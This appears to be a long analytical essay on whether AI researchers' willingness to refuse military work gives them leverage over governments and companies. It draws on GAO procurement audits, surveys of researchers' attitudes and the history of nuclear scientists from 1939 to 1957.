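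The auditors' evidence complicates this, because agencies often buy AI as a continuing service, with the supplier running the system and delivering its results. Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems said that the quality of the supplier's service affected results more than the quality of the model's algorithms. Suppliers' staff therefore still matter after delivery. However, the sample covered only 13 purchases at four agencies, and GAO did not choose it to be representative. The purchases ranged from maintenance software with a chatbot to battlefield targeting, so they are weak evidence about a general-purpose model on a secret network.

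Continuing service mostly strengthens the company rather than its researchers, because the customer's contract is with the company. But the state can also refuse or drop a supplier. Suppliers of AI targeting software for the XM-30, a planned army combat vehicle, proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million annually in total, and the Army refused. A senior official at the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, told the auditors that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, a search engine that Google overtook. The official was worried about obsolescence, but an agency that can drop a supplier whose product is outdated can also drop one that objects to how its product is used.

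The shortage of engineers also affects transparency. Officials at all five agencies the auditors questioned, including the Defense Department, said they lacked access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers when they bought AI. Department of Veterans Affairs officials struggled to write criteria for choosing between bidders. Project Maven began without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly. Its managers later found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables.

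An agency that cannot check whether a product works will have trouble showing an auditor or a legislature how it uses the product, even if it wants to. Objectors who stay away from government may make this worse, because the state needs competent people to produce disclosures. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with leading AI companies fell outside the normal procurement rules, and GAO had previously found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

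### Whether automation is shrinking researchers' leverage

Lovely thinks AI workers' power is near its peak because they are working to make themselves unnecessary. The companies' main goal is an AI system that can do AI research by itself, so that they could spend money on computer chips instead of their most expensive staff. When Lovely wrote in May 2026, there was growing talk that this might happen within the year, though he expected it to take longer.

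Partial automation could raise the leverage of the remaining workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 engineers improve a model, AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, and the laboratory keeps ten of them. Losing one engineer used to reduce output by 1 per cent and now reduces it by 10 per cent. Ten people can also agree on a demand more easily than a hundred. But the laboratory could rehire from the 90 it let go, so the ten gain leverage only if they can do something the others could not. If AI later takes over the remaining tenth of the work, they have no labour left to withhold. This rise and fall in leverage fits Lovely's claim, and when the fall comes depends on how quickly AI takes over the last part of the work.

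AI already helps a great deal with programming. Lovely notes that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, once found that AI tools made open-source programmers less productive but later found significant gains. Faster programming lets fewer engineers do the same work, but it does not show that anyone can do without the people who decide which experiments are worth running.

Layoffs also suggest that ordinary engineers have less leverage, and the Google employees who spoke to Fortune cited them as one reason they had lost theirs. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Project Maven, said that after the Maven protest Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to find each other. These are the impressions of critics of the company, and they don't show how much of the lost leverage is due to AI rather than ordinary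 cost-cutting.

Billion-dollar pay packages, however, suggest that companies do not expect to replace top researchers soon, although a short lead over rivals may be worth that much to them. DeepMind's years without layoffs are further evidence, and union organisers could not exaggerate that record as easily as they could managers' worries.

Going by these figures, engineers in general seem to have lost leverage, while a small number of leading researchers seem to have kept or gained it. The official vacancy statistics describe the larger group, and much of its scarcity is due to low public pay, slow hiring and the government's own cuts. The evidence on the smaller group is mostly pay and testimony, and it shows that their employers depend on them. The state depends on them only indirectly, through those employers.

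DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that researchers too are replaceable. Lovely reports that they are considering "research strikes" if Google refuses their demands. Staff would keep making minor updates but hold back work likely to improve Gemini significantly. Such a strike would hurt Google mainly by slowing it against its rivals, and would lose much of its force if AI could produce the improvements instead. Union membership in the field is low, at 3.7 per cent of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs, against 10 per cent in other industries.

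If AI research were automated, governments would still depend on the few companies that own the best models, but those companies would no longer need to persuade their staff. Executives could still refuse a government's terms, but employees could no longer force them to.

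## Surveys and experiments: what researchers say they would refuse, and what they do

An employer considering a military contract has to guess how many of its staff would leave over it. Most surveys measure something easier, such as whether people approve of military work or feel uncomfortable about it. Few respondents have ever had to choose between a job and a principle, so even those who say they would resign are predicting their own behaviour.

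### Recent surveys

No large survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would refuse military work. The closest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Respondents clearly wanted governments to favour health care and education when funding AI, and were much less keen on military AI. Someone could hold this view about public money and still work happily on a defence contract.

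The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 11 per cent of the 3,718 answers concerned malicious use, and one of these listed armed forces alongside "bad actors" and "profit-hungry corporations". Only 0.6 per cent, or about 22 people, named a lack of clarity about how models are developed or used. Many more might support disclosure if asked directly, but few seem likely to make it their first demand.

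Two-thirds of respondents thought that the people who build an AI system are responsible for its effects once it is in use. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues also saw some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for how it is used. A researcher who thinks this way has little reason to ask what a customer is doing with a model. The survey is also weak evidence about the workers with the most leverage, because 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

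*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) compared the beliefs of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States with their job applications. The researchers asked which companies they had applied to, and only then how they felt about their labour serving military purposes or four other ends. They asked those who objected strongly to military use but had applied to Amazon or Alphabet, Google's parent company, to explain. Most participants ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Those whose applications conflicted with their views often said that they wanted the money or could not avoid unethical employers, and one would have taken an internship with any employer to escape homelessness.

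The sample is small, and applying for a job is not the same as taking it. Students looking for a first job are much less free to refuse than a leading researcher with several offers. But the belief that every employer is compromised could affect senior researchers too, since those who want to work on the most capable models have few potential employers that do not supply the Pentagon.

Stated willingness to do defence work can be as poor a guide to behaviour as stated objection. The European Commission's *Study on the Attractiveness of the Defence Industry* drew on a survey of more than 2,600 students and young professionals, most with little or no connection to defence. Some 58 per cent found a defence career attractive, but only 6 per cent of those looking for work planned to pursue one, according to The Brussels Times' *EU study finds stark disconnect between defence appeal and active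 job pursuit*. The respondents were not AI researchers, but the gap is a reason not to take either kind of answer literally.

The union drive at DeepMind's London office cannot stand in for a survey either, since Fortune reported that the general staff had not voted.

### How answers change with the use

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17 per cent) responded. They rated their support for researchers working on several military uses of AI, from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support). On average, respondents firmly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons (−1.3) and slightly opposed work on surveillance (−0.3), but mildly supported work on logistics (0.5).

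Zhang and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if their own organisation took on work they opposed, and 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. Google's experience a year earlier suggests that far fewer would leave. At least 12 people resigned over Project Maven, or 0.3 per cent of the number who signed the petition against it. The comparison is partly unfair to the researchers, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and Google gave in, so people who might have left no longer had to. But the survey answer also covers people who would threaten to resign and then stay, and few people are known to have left in 2026, when Google did not give in.

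The other main study from this period, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), found less opposition. It surveyed AI professionals at American companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Thirty-eight per cent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, and nearly 40 per cent were neutral. Only 7 per cent felt extremely negative.

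They also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five invented contracts that their employer might bid for, and said how willing they would be to work on it. One contract used machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, and 86 per cent were willing. Another supplied augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, and 42 per cent were willing. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the difference should reflect the use rather than differences between respondents. Running the project jointly with allies had no significant effect.

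The percentages come from small groups, 18 of 21 people for the weather project and 8 of 19 for the headsets, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 70 percentage points. Aiken and colleagues reported only 160 replies, or 4 per cent of those contacted, though CSET later gave 164 replies and a rate of 1.4 per cent. None of the contracts involved an autonomous weapon, the use that Zhang's respondents opposed most.

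RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, with a response rate of 1.1 per cent. According to CSET, 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, while most were comfortable with AI that audits payments or helps after natural disasters. Executive Gov (2022) reported that at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

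| Use of AI | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 524 researchers, 2019 | −1.3 on a scale from −2 to +2 |
| Military surveillance | The same | −0.3 |
| Military logistics | The same | 0.5 |
| Weather prediction for US disaster relief | 21 AI professionals, 2020 | 86% willing to work on it |
| Headsets for US soldiers | 19 AI professionals, 2020 | 42% willing to work on it |
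| Lethal force without supervision | 1,178 software engineers, 2020–21 | 71% uncomfortable |

These results suggest that far more researchers would support a demand to stay out of autonomous weapons than a demand to refuse all military work. The narrower demand is hard to apply, however, when one contract for a general-purpose model covers logistics, surveillance and targeting.

Aiken and colleagues also asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract. For the battlefield projects, the most common answer was to avoid working on them, and very few said they would protest publicly or resign. Avoidance protects the individual's conscience, but the manager can give the work to someone else without disclosing or limiting anything.

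### The funder and the threat

Some of the reluctance concerns the Pentagon itself. When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason not to work on its projects, 59 per cent of respondents mentioned causing harm. The next most common reasons were constraints on research (such as being unable to publish), money and bureaucracy. Fewer than half trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest, while more than three-quarters trusted their own employer to do so.

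However, only 31 per cent of respondents knew who was funding their projects more than half the time, so few could have acted on a preference about funders. Among those who did know, 56 per cent considered the funding source at least moderately important in deciding whether to take part. Requiring companies to tell staff who funds their work would therefore let more employees refuse it, without revealing secrets about how the military uses the results.

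The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, shortly before Aiken and colleagues ran their survey, and two-thirds of respondents had never heard of them. After being offered a link to the principles, more than half said these made no difference, but nearly all the others said they were now more willing to work on Pentagon projects. An ethics commitment may make recruitment easier without binding anybody, which gives a government a reason to offer one instead of an enforceable limit.

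A foreign threat seems to motivate mainly those who are already willing. Of the 53 respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work, 21 (about 40 per cent) said that a greater threat to the United States would make them more willing, against 3 of the 33 (9 per cent) who felt negative. Those who felt negative responded more to the type of work than to a threat, and 45 per cent of them said they would be more willing if the project were administrative or had no combat use.

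In RAND's survey, nearly 90 per cent thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from aggression. All these surveys took place before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and before companies began selling general-purpose chatbots to armies. Reuters' *Mission before money* (2025) gives the war, doubts about American protection and the chance to make money as reasons people in Europe have since joined defence start-ups.

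### Giving up pay

Survey respondents can say they would resign without having to do it, so it is more revealing to see whether people accept lower pay for work they approve of. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral research, some from firms that let their scientists publish and some from firms that did not. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get offers that are better in every respect, which would distort comparisons between people. Firms that allowed publishing offered roughly a quarter less. At that rate, a firm that forbids publishing would have to pay about a third more to compete.

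Secret research takes away this freedom, so a government may have to pay scientists extra to do classified work. But someone who improves a commercial model can often keep publishing while the army uses the product, so the government avoids that cost.

Other economists have varied what applicants know about an employer. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry business for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They randomly varied the wage they offered and whether they described the work as socially oriented. The description brought in 25 per cent more applicants, about as many as a 36 per cent rise in pay. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano hired workers on two online marketplaces and found that they asked for less money when told about the employer's social responsibility.

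None of these studies involved military AI, and the field experiments concerned short, routine jobs. They also tested the appeal of a good employer, and people might not give up as much pay to avoid a bad one. DeepMind's 2014 sale is a closer case, since its founders took less money from a buyer that accepted a ban on military use. But they also obtained an ethics board and may have had other reasons to prefer Google, so it is unclear how much of the money they gave up for the ban.

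### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. Signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that kill people without a human deciding to. The signers included Demis Hassabis and his two co-founders at DeepMind, Elon Musk, and Jeff Dean of Google. The pledge was an ethics commitment with no one to enforce it.

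Hassabis still runs DeepMind, whose Gemini models the Pentagon may use for any lawful purpose, which could include autonomous weapons because American law does not forbid them. Musk's company xAI has sold its models to the Pentagon too. Whether either man has broken the pledge depends on what it means to "support" an autonomous weapon, and selling a general-purpose model that might end up in one is a remote kind of support. It also depends on what the military does with the models on secret networks, which most signers have no way of learning. A pledge about uses is therefore very hard to check without disclosure, even for the people who made it.

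Dean acted on his views publicly once, in March 2026, when he was one of more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The brief supported a competitor's right to refuse but did not commit Google to refusing anything, and Google signed its own deal the following month.

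When Turner first published his account of the affair, Dean was still at Google, and Turner presented him as having stayed despite his pledge. After Dean left in August, Turner added a note saying that Dean had honoured the pledge. Nothing public links the departure to the Pentagon contract, however, and Dean said his team wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Leaving may have satisfied the pledge whatever the motive, but unless Google's managers believe he left because of the contract, his departure cannot show them that military contracts lose the company staff.

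Organisations can also hesitate to turn informal support into a public commitment. In February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, Turner attended a conference in Paris hosted by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its chair, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In a show of hands, nearly everyone favoured a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business freely. Russell said the association would probably poll its members, and its interim director encouraged people to join to take part.

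According to Turner, who had lobbied for the statement, the association then dropped the poll and never issued the statement. He writes that the director gave him several reasons, including a lack of time and uncertainty about which principle to cite. The show of hands had covered only a company's right to set its own terms. When Turner asked what Google and OpenAI should do, Russell replied that it seemed to be up to them whether to take the same stand.

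### Who joins in the first place

Some of the strongest objectors never appear in these comparisons because they avoided military employers from the start. Economists call this sorting. People choose jobs that suit their tastes, so each employer's staff come to differ from the profession as a whole. Some of Aiken's respondents said concerns about the Defense Department had affected where they worked or which projects they took on.

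The same survey shows why sorting is difficult to measure. Respondents whose employers had held Pentagon contracts were more positive about such work, especially if they had worked on it themselves. Willing people may have chosen those employers, or the experience may have made them more willing. The European Commission found that people who knew more about the defence sector viewed it more favourably, which has the same two possible explanations.

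Military service is a clearer sign that defence contractors and Silicon Valley firms recruit different kinds of people, because it usually comes before a career in software. Almost 20 per cent of the defence-contractor engineers in RAND's survey had served in the US armed forces, compared with less than 2 per cent of those in Silicon Valley, according to Executive Gov.

Defence employers have also found many more willing specialists in recent years. Zeki, a firm that collects data on AI talent, counted 144 top AI engineers in Europe's defence sector in 2014 and 1,700 in 2024, while the American figure rose from 487 to 6,927 (Gulf Today, 2025). The whole field grew enormously over that decade, so these counts do not show that a larger share of specialists now accepts defence work. Stanford University students used to protest against defence companies at career fairs, but a fair there solely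 for defence employers recently drew 300 students, according to Marketplace, a radio programme.

A defence company whose employees are willing to do military work is unlikely to face a revolt over disclosure, and objectors who work elsewhere cannot put pressure on it by threatening to quit. Google is different because many of its researchers joined while it was promising not to build weapons. A company that changes its policy after hiring people ends up with objectors a defence contractor would not have attracted, which may be why the best-known protests have happened at companies with mostly civilian products.

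The staff of such a company can still become more willing to do military work over time as people leave. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers object to its military contracts. Each year 20 per cent of the objectors leave, as do 5 per cent of everyone else, and one in ten of the replacements objects. After five years the laboratory has about 125 objectors. Its managers could then truthfully report that opposition among staff had fallen by more than half, although nobody had changed their mind.

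## Archival history: scientists in nuclear weapons programmes, 1939 to 1957

The archives of the first nuclear programmes show what scientists did when governments needed them about as badly as any state has ever needed researchers, whereas surveys record what researchers think they would do. In March 1939 only two laboratories, in Paris and at Columbia University in New York, were running the experiment that would help to show whether an atomic bomb was possible. For about a year physicists could largely decide what governments learned about the subject, but they never had the same power over what governments did with the bomb.

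### The physicists' own secrecy

A neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy, a process called fission. If each split also frees enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it sets off a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a weapon since 1933. In early 1939 he tried to persuade colleagues in the democracies to stop publishing on the subject. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to prove who had made each discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately.

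Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct the 1939 attempt to withhold fission results from publication. Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist at Columbia, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues. Leading British physicists supported the plan. Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused in early April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American news release had already suggested that a group in Washington had beaten the French to their main result.

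Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, tentatively attributes the refusal to a single letter that an American group had published before everyone had joined the pact. Weart, who had Joliot's papers, is more reliable. Whatever the reason, one laboratory's refusal ended the pact, because the Americans saw no point in withholding what the French would publish. On 22 April the Paris team published an estimate that each fission freed between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly warned their governments, and both governments began to support research.

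In February 1940 Leo Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor, and he later recalled using it as a threat to seek a larger nuclear programme. Albert Einstein wrote on his behalf that the paper would appear if the US government took no interest in the work. The government's uranium committee then met and asked Szilard to hold the paper back. This is a rare case of a scientist getting something from a state by threatening disclosure.

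The committee would not impose censorship, but an admiral who attended in April 1940 suggested that the scientists do it themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him any sensitive paper on fission. His subcommittee passed the papers round by post and decided which to withhold. Smyth calls the arrangement "a purely voluntary one", and it stopped American publication on fission within weeks.

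Joliot's objections carried little weight by then. France was falling to the German army, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed withholding papers six months earlier. Breit also promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so authors gave up less by waiting. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, the *Physical Review*, so a few editors could enforce the rule.

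The secrecy may have hurt Germany's nuclear research. Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he kept it secret when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart claims only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because the German project was also small and divided.

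Fermi later remarked that secrecy "was not started by generals" (quoted in Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of whether governments could classify AI research). The physicists controlled disclosure in 1940 because no army yet had a secret project. When the US Army took over the work in 1942, it kept the secrecy and the physicists lost control of it. Their silence had itself been a clue to Soviet physicists, who noticed that well-known American names had vanished from the journals.

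### Objections inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In early 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, because he feared Germany would build one first. Late that year the head of the team, James Chadwick, told him the Germans had given up. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

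Security officers had compiled a file accusing Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, but Chadwick still asked him not to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife in Poland. His exit put no pressure on the project because he had asked for no concession, the laboratory had plenty of other physicists, and nobody who stayed learned that he had left on principle. We know his motive mainly from a memoir he published about forty years later.

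By 1945 Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had designed the first reactors, had done most of its share of the work. Its scientists had time to think about how the army would use the bomb, and the army needed them less than it needed the staff at Los Alamos. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, had joined the laboratory on condition that he could put his views to a senior policymaker before the United States used such a weapon. In June 1945 he and six colleagues, including Szilard, proposed showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before dropping it on Japan. Franck took their report to Washington but had to leave it with an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war.

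The government asked four physicists of its own choosing, Fermi, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, about alternatives to using the bomb militarily. They replied, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use," as quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Franck had secured the right to be heard when the laboratory most wanted him. But that right did not oblige the government to agree, and it could easily find equally eminent scientists who gave different advice.

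Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. The first version asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war and drew 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. He rewrote it to attract more signers. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, had 70 signers including Szilard. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Their main demand was therefore partly that the government disclose its terms to Japan and the public.

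Few people had the chance to sign the petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had told workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks, so many did not know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced uranium, the petition spread quickly until military officers stopped it on the ground that it implied a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, where support would have mattered most, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, and Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened.

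Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nichols passed it to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to Stimson then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The army had tested the bomb on 16 July, the day before the date on the petition, and received orders on 25 July to use it.

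The delay probably made little difference to the outcome. On 1 June, Truman's advisers had recommended using the bomb, and the signers had already finished their part of it. They did not threaten to stop work, and by then a strike in Chicago would not have prevented the two bombings in August. Chicago scientists were also divided. In a poll of 150 of them that July, 46 per cent favoured a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Officials could read "military demonstration" as approval of something close to what happened at Hiroshima.

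The army kept track of the petition's signers. Two undated lists mark each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date when the person left the project. Gene Dannen, the petition's online editor, thinks officials drew up the lists in late 1945 and late 1946, and he concludes that officials used them for retaliation. The lists don't prove that, but they suggest that somebody wanted to know which objectors the project could do without.

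Groves also looked for evidence that Szilard had given secrets to the British but found none. Szilard's fame protected him from serious harm, but the junior signers had no such protection. According to the Nuclear Museum, few signers continued in weapons work after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others still objected to making the weapons. It is therefore impossible to say how many of them the government punished.

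### Civilian control and legal secrecy

Scientists had far more influence in the year after Hiroshima. In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have let serving officers hold top posts in a powerful new atomic commission and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first supported it. Younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos opposed it and formed associations, which they joined into a federation. The federation lobbied Congress and briefed journalists from a small office in Washington.

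Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill, and a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Five civilians took charge of the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in January 1947, and it remained under civilian control until Congress abolished it in 1974. Civilian control was the longest-lasting gain that scientists won by campaigning in the early nuclear age.

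The scientists acted before Congress had settled on a policy, when legislators knew almost nothing about atomic energy and wanted someone to explain it. These are close to the conditions under which Belfield expected experts to persuade governments without withholding labour. Many wartime scientists were also going back to universities, which gave officials a reason to make government laboratories more attractive. But the campaign also had strong allies. Officials in Truman's administration disliked the May-Johnson bill because it would have given the president little control over the commission, and McMahon wanted to lead on the most important new subject in the Senate. The scientists probably helped to kill the bill, but they could hardly have done so without these allies.

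The scientists did much worse on openness. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while senators were working on McMahon's bill. They added a military committee to advise the AEC and retitled one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The new law created a category, "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing their materials or using those materials for power, unless the AEC chose to release it. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Anyone who disclosed it to harm the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

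The Act also obliged the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people who would see restricted data. Scientists had campaigned to take atomic energy away from the army, but Congress gave the civilian commission a stronger legal basis for secrecy than the army had had, and a way to exclude individuals. The secrecy outlived the commission, and Mark and Scher cite the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

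The army did release some of its wartime research at about the same time. In February 1946 Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and four others signed recommendations on what to publish. APS News (2024) calls the recommendations "a plea for transparency", but according to the document's opening words, the army itself wished to relax its restrictions where national security allowed. The signers' advice is therefore weak evidence of leverage, because the army had already decided to disclose something.

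Civilian control did not restrain the American weapons programme. Under the Atomic Energy Commission, the stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to about 300 in 1950.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The Act gave scientists a permanent role advising the AEC through a General Advisory Committee, whose members had full access to secrets. Oppenheimer chaired it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in October the AEC asked the committee whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima weapon.

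The eight members present all advised against a crash programme. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the country should never produce the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. The committee also recommended declassifying enough about the bomb for the government to make a public statement of policy. The government declined to open the debate. The public learned of the question mainly because Senator Johnson mentioned the bomb on television on 1 November.

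The AEC's commissioners voted three to two against the crash programme, and Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. Military chiefs, senior legislators and other scientists, among them Teller and Lawrence, supported the programme, and Truman seems to have cared most about whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon. The advisers had inside knowledge and great prestige, and they spoke before the decision. But they offered only advice, and the president could get the opposite advice from physicists nearly as eminent.

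Some physicists went further and withheld their work. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, declined to join Teller's work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Teller had trouble recruiting others. In February 1950 Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly urged the government to promise never to use the bomb first, but it made no such promise. Bethe joined the work after the Korean War began that summer, partly hoping to prove that the weapon was impossible.

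How much these refusals delayed the programme is still disputed. Teller blamed Oppenheimer's opposition for years of delay. Bethe argued that the project had lacked a workable idea rather than people, and the chronology supports him. Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a workable design in early 1951, most of the objecting advisers then accepted the programme, and Los Alamos tested a full-scale device in November 1952. A larger group might have found the design sooner, but nobody can measure how much sooner.

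Teller also wanted a second weapons laboratory, because he thought Los Alamos was not committed to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's committee repeatedly advised against it. The air force threatened to sponsor a laboratory of its own, and the AEC opened the second laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Its first tests failed badly, so it could not quickly replace Los Alamos. But over time it gave the government a rival source of bomb designs and advice, so reluctance at any one laboratory mattered less.

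In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its chairman was now Lewis Strauss, a former commissioner who had favoured the crash programme. The charges covered Oppenheimer's past links with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954 and found him loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the result by four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the bomb project, dissented.

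The government could withdraw a clearance far more easily than it could impose a criminal penalty, because it did not have to prove a crime. In Oppenheimer's case, its lawyer could use secret documents that Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance to see, and the FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phone calls, including those with his lawyers. Losing his clearance also ended Oppenheimer's access to information about the programme, which had made him a useful critic.

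Historians mostly agree that Strauss's hostility and the quarrel over nuclear policy drove the case, but they differ on whether Oppenheimer would have kept his clearance without that quarrel. He had admitted that in 1943 he lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations and said that his views about the hydrogen bomb played no part. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision, saying the process had been unfair.

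The government lost little by excluding Oppenheimer, because he had left Los Alamos in 1945 and was by then an adviser it no longer wanted to hear. Hundreds of Los Alamos staff protested, and many physicists shunned Teller for testifying against him, but there was no mass departure and weapons work continued. The Nuclear Museum traces some of the distrust behind the investigations of the 1950s back to Szilard's petition. That link is hard to prove, though in both cases officials treated advice they disliked as a security matter.

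### Dismissals in France and the Soviet Union

Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep fission secret in 1939, became the scientific head of France's atomic energy commission when the government founded it in 1945. He was also a prominent Communist. In March 1950 he launched an international appeal to ban atomic weapons, and in April he told a party congress that progressive scientists would never give any of their science to a war against the Soviet Union. The prime minister, Georges Bidault, dismissed him on 28 April.

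France had no approved bomb programme in 1950, so Joliot-Curie was refusing work that the state had not yet asked him to do. The commission had other able physicists, and his former collaborator Francis Perrin succeeded him a year later. France then built plutonium reactors and tested a bomb in 1960. The ten-year gap does not show how much his refusal achieved, because French governments were slow to commit to a weapon and short of money. He might have lost the job anyway because of his politics, since the government was removing Communists from sensitive posts.

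Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the best-known Soviet physicists, sat on the committee that Stalin created in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in October and November asking to leave. He complained that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. He also proposed that administrators' orders take effect only with a scientist's signature. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Kapitsa added a postscript asking Stalin to show Beria the letter.

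Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee in December 1945. In August 1946 the government removed him as head of the Soviet oxygen industry and as director of the physics institute it had built for him in the 1930s. The official reason was that his oxygen machines were inefficient. He did small experiments at his country house until Beria's fall in 1953, and he got his institute back in 1955.

Later accounts portrayed Kapitsa as having refused on principle to build the bomb. Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian who has read the letters, doubts this in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (1991, published under the spelling Kozhevnikov). Kapitsa complained that he had responsibility without the power to do things his own way, asked for a single leader and hinted that Igor Kurchatov, then the project's scientific head, had not earned the job. Kojevnikov thinks the threat to resign may have been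 a bargaining move to gain control of the project. If so, Kapitsa overestimated how much Stalin needed him.

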